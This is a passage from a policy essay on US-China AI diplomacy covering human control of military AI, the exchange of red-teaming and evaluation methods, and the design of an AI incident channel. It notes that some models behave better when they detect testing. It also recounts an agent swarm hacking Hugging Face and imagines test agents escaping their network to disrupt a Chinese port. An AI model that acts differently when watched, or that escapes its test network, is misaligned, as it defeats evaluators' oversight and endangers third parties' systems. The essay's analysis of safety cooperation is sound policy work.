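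China also mistrusts American motives. Kimmel cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The claim has some basis. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and none of the roughly 150 organisations it allowed to use the model to find and repair their own security flaws were Chinese. In June the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's models themselves. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown in an essay that also said a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". He may well be right about both, but Chinese readers will notice that the people most worried about AI safety often want China to stay behind.

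McGuire's aims for the talks will not reassure that reader either. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They warn against using the talks to press China to give up open models, because Chinese officials would see this as a backdoor attempt to restrain China's competitiveness. The risks are real for China too, since a model that helps criminals break into banks endangers Chinese banks as well as American ones. But China will be more receptive to an American safety proposal if it requires as much of American companies as of Chinese ones.

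### Talking without trust

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the substance of the AI talks "will come only after mutual trust is built". If so, it may take a long time. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagrees. He told Lim and Kok that the proposed incident channel did not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they shared vulnerabilities.

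Sun has the better argument for simple commitments. A government that warns its rival about a runaway cyberattack also protects itself, and neither side needs to trust the other's intentions to want the warning. But past crisis lines have gone unanswered, so a shared interest does not guarantee a response. Nor is it enough for limits on what each side may build, because a country that keeps such a limit loses if the other secretly cheats. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this and would postpone red lines and release restrictions until repeated exchanges have restored a minimum of trust.

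Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate twelve possible topics for dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey was small and Kimmel drew most of the participants from his own contacts, so the results are only suggestive. When he combined the ratings for feasibility and value, terrorists and other non-state actors ranked near the top, as did chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The two governments' interests largely coincide on these dangers.

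## Military AI, risk evaluation and incident warnings

The two governments' first specific agreement on AI concerned nuclear risk, which Kimmel's former officials rated highly. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI as of mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By late November, they had also reached a looser understanding on other military decisions and promised to set up an incident channel.

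### Human control of weapons

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to fire. A president who orders a nuclear strike relies on satellite and radar warnings, analysts' estimates of what the enemy is doing, and a list of options from staff. AI could do all of that work and leave the president a few minutes to accept or reject its conclusion, and a human would still have made the decision. The United States' own policy, adopted in 2022, was broader because it also kept humans involved in the actions that inform the president's choice. The Lima sentence also does not define human control or give either side a way to check on the other.

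The Geneva talks probably did little to produce the commitment, since Washington was already publicly pressing China to make it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* describes Geneva as a meeting about military uses of AI, which would make a link plausible, but the two governments did not describe it that way.

The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and vaguer. In one interview, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any" decision would forbid these guns,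 but a rule about "major" operations probably would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has already reached consensus that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. After more than ten years of discussion, the group is still debating whether putting this principle into effect requires new rules.

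China also did not endorse the main American effort in this field, a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in February 2023. The declaration is a non-binding list of good practices, such as testing systems thoroughly and being able to switch off one that misbehaves, and dozens of states endorsed it. None of the accounts of the 2026 summits mentions a change, so China's refusal presumably still holds. It fits Cai Cuihong's objection to schemes that Americans had defined alone. Xi could present the statements in Lima and Shenzhen as partly his own, which he could not do with a text from the State Department.

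Besides principles, the two militaries could usefully tell each other which decisions they reserve for people, how they test their drones, and what their unmanned vessels will do when they meet the other side's ships. Both would gain, since neither wants a software fault to start a war. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren suggest using existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, including the regular talks in which the two armed forces discuss their encounters at sea and in the air. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

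It would be very hard to check whether either side kept its word. Satellite photos can show a missile silo but not whether a person or a program chose the target, and a drone that asks permission before firing may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting. An officer who approves everything the computer recommends would also satisfy a requirement to keep a human in the loop. The nuclear commitment can survive without inspections because no leader wants to let a machine decide whether to launch. With smaller weapons, however, commanders on both sides will be tempted to let drones attack without a radio link, because the enemy may be jamming it.

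### Sharing tests without sharing secrets

Risk evaluation is a better candidate for detailed exchange. Both countries' tests are new and mostly unstandardised, so each side has something to learn from the other. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares the tests to crash tests for cars, except that a model changes after its release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. He would begin with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, but they should withhold both the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model and any specialised knowledge they have fed into models in fields such as biology.

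Evaluators testing whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus could tell the other government how many novices they recruited, how much time the novices had, how a comparison group with only internet access performed, and what result would alarm them. They would withhold the laboratory steps and the model's answers. For a hacking test, they could share exercises built on flaws that software companies have already fixed.

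Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a score shows little about how a developer trained the model. It does show how capable the model is, which a competitor would like to know. Singer wants the American government to work closely with developers so that officials do not reveal anything by accident, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

The two countries would also have to want to test for the same things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The documents included regulations, draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages, picked out 430 passages, and sorted these by the risk or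 governance method they discussed. They graded an overlap as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
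| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is rated strongest on largely uncontroversial subjects, moderate on dangerous capabilities, and weak on information disclosure. The weak rating is a discouraging sign for any exchange of test results between the two sides.

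The study's details on dangerous capabilities are more useful than its grades. CAICT, a Chinese government-linked research academy, tested whether models would produce forbidden text about hazardous chemicals, which it grouped with gambling and pornography under "content security". Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon builder could already find on the internet. A model that recites a textbook page about nerve agents would fail the Chinese test but add little danger in the American sense. Another might refuse every crude question and still help a trained chemist solve the step he was stuck on. The Chinese approach comes from the same tradition as the 2023 security assessment, which Huang discussed as a compliance cost. That approach was already shifting in 2024, when CAICT moved the chemicals to a category for red lines.

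Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and for American evidence they relied heavily on the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Only three of the documents came from American companies. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members had sorted the passages. The team also warns that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. The study is best read as a description of official and corporate language two years before Mythos.

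Their main recommendation, which has held up well, is that the two governments discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security and ways to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, while standards bodies deal with the reliability of ordinary commercial products. Companies that sell AI abroad need common product standards anyway, so standards bodies can do this work without waiting for a summit.

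Practice in the two countries seems to have moved closer since then. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. This is better evidence of a shared concern than similar wording in white papers. But American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), which reviewed thirty AI companies, found that 60 percent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products or customers. The review measured reports of threats, not test results, so it cannot show how many Chinese developers test for extreme risks or publish what they find. A firm may also test carefully and show the results only to its regulator.

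Washington could check China's test results more easily than its weapons, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and American evaluators can download them and repeat the tests. Chinese evaluators cannot do this with the best American models, whose developers keep the weights private and, as with Mythos, may refuse access altogether. China would therefore have to take American results largely on trust. The two governments could reduce the imbalance by running harmless test questions submitted by the other side, but a developer could still run them on a weaker version of its model. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, which would mislead both governments.

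Exchanging test methods does not oblige either country to act on a bad result. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested a more ambitious agenda, in which the two countries would agree on a definition of urgent safety concerns and share AI research. A common definition seems achievable. Sharing research is harder because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too, and Congress would scrutinize the exchange.

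### What the incident channel is so far

In June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks, Christian Ruhl proposed a channel of this kind in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), drawing inspiration from the past. The governments took more than two years to agree to one, and their September 2026 announcement of it is a single sentence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The American version is an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese version differs only in using "AI" instead of "SI".

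The term "incident" had not been defined, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

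*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by IAPS researchers Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, contains the most detailed public design. It defines an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse does not count. Either side could send voluntary notices, which would contain only technical facts and no accusations. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because military contacts are usually the first to suffer in a political dispute. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. For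 the Chinese side, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration.

This division of labour is sensible, but Bessent's Treasury has led the talks so far and may not want to hand over the channel.

### A hypothetical accident

Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Suppose an American company launches a similar swarm as a security exercise, and it escapes the test network, gets into a Chinese port's computers and stops the cranes.

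In the first hour, the port's engineers see a skilled intrusion coming from servers in the United States. It could be the work of the American military or a criminal gang using an American model, or it could be an accident. If the agents are also breaking into a Brazilian university and a bakery in Ohio, an accident looks more likely, but a careful attacker could target those places as cover. Officials in Beijing who fear more attacks have to decide quickly whether to cut off networks or strike back at the servers.

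The American government may know less about the intrusion than the Chinese engineers do, because it relies on the company to discover that its agents are missing and tell someone, presumably CAISI. Washington can then send a notice with the time the agents started, the network addresses they are using, the flaw they are exploiting, and the minute the company will shut them down. Chinese engineers can compare most of this with their own logs. If the intrusion stops on time, Beijing knows that the sender controlled the agents.

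That does not prove it was an accident, since an attacker would control them too. Stronger evidence is that Washington explained how to stop the intrusion while it was under way, which an attacker would have little reason to do. A notice sent after the port has recovered on its own and Beijing has complained publicly is much weaker evidence, because it looks like an excuse.

The case exposes a difficulty in Elmgren and Koh's design. They would reasonably send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, but in the first hour nobody in Beijing can tell whether this is such an act. Their channel would have to accept unclear cases and let officials move them elsewhere later.

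It could also fail on the American side before anyone contacted China. The company's lawyers might want to wait, and American intelligence officers might prefer not to reveal a flaw they were using. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher at RSIS, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Godek and Elmgren propose including industry representatives in the working groups and having the two sides review each incident afterwards. A review would let China ask when the American government had learned of the escape and compare the answer with the time of the notice. This is the nearest thing to a compliance check, and it depends on both sides bringing honest records.

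### Unanswered calls

The main reason to doubt the channel is that earlier ones went unanswered or unused during crises. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in 2001 after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. A separate line between the defence ministries went unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. That line also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so in the port example, a call requested when the cranes stopped would begin two days later.

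China apparently chose silence to show displeasure, and it could do so again. Poor equipment does not explain this record. Sun Chenghao argues that named contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents would help both sides establish facts and intentions early, when the danger of miscalculation is greatest. These measures would help only if each side responds when the other contacts it.

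AI incidents differ from those crises because Beijing has a practical reason to listen while an agent is still moving through Chinese networks. When American officials called about Belgrade, the bombs had already fallen, and China had little to lose by letting them wait. Chinese officials are also preparing for AI incidents at home, and their 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh think this shared sense of danger is the best protection against China demanding concessions in return for taking part.

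The channel would also work better as a system of written notices than as a telephone line, because an engineer in Beijing could act on a list of network addresses even if a minister had forbidden anyone to reply. Elmgren and Koh suggest modelling it on the State Department centre that already exchanges notifications to reduce nuclear risk. They also want regular exchanges when nothing is wrong, to keep the channel in working order. With a weekly test message, each government would find out within days that the other had stopped answering, rather than during an accident.
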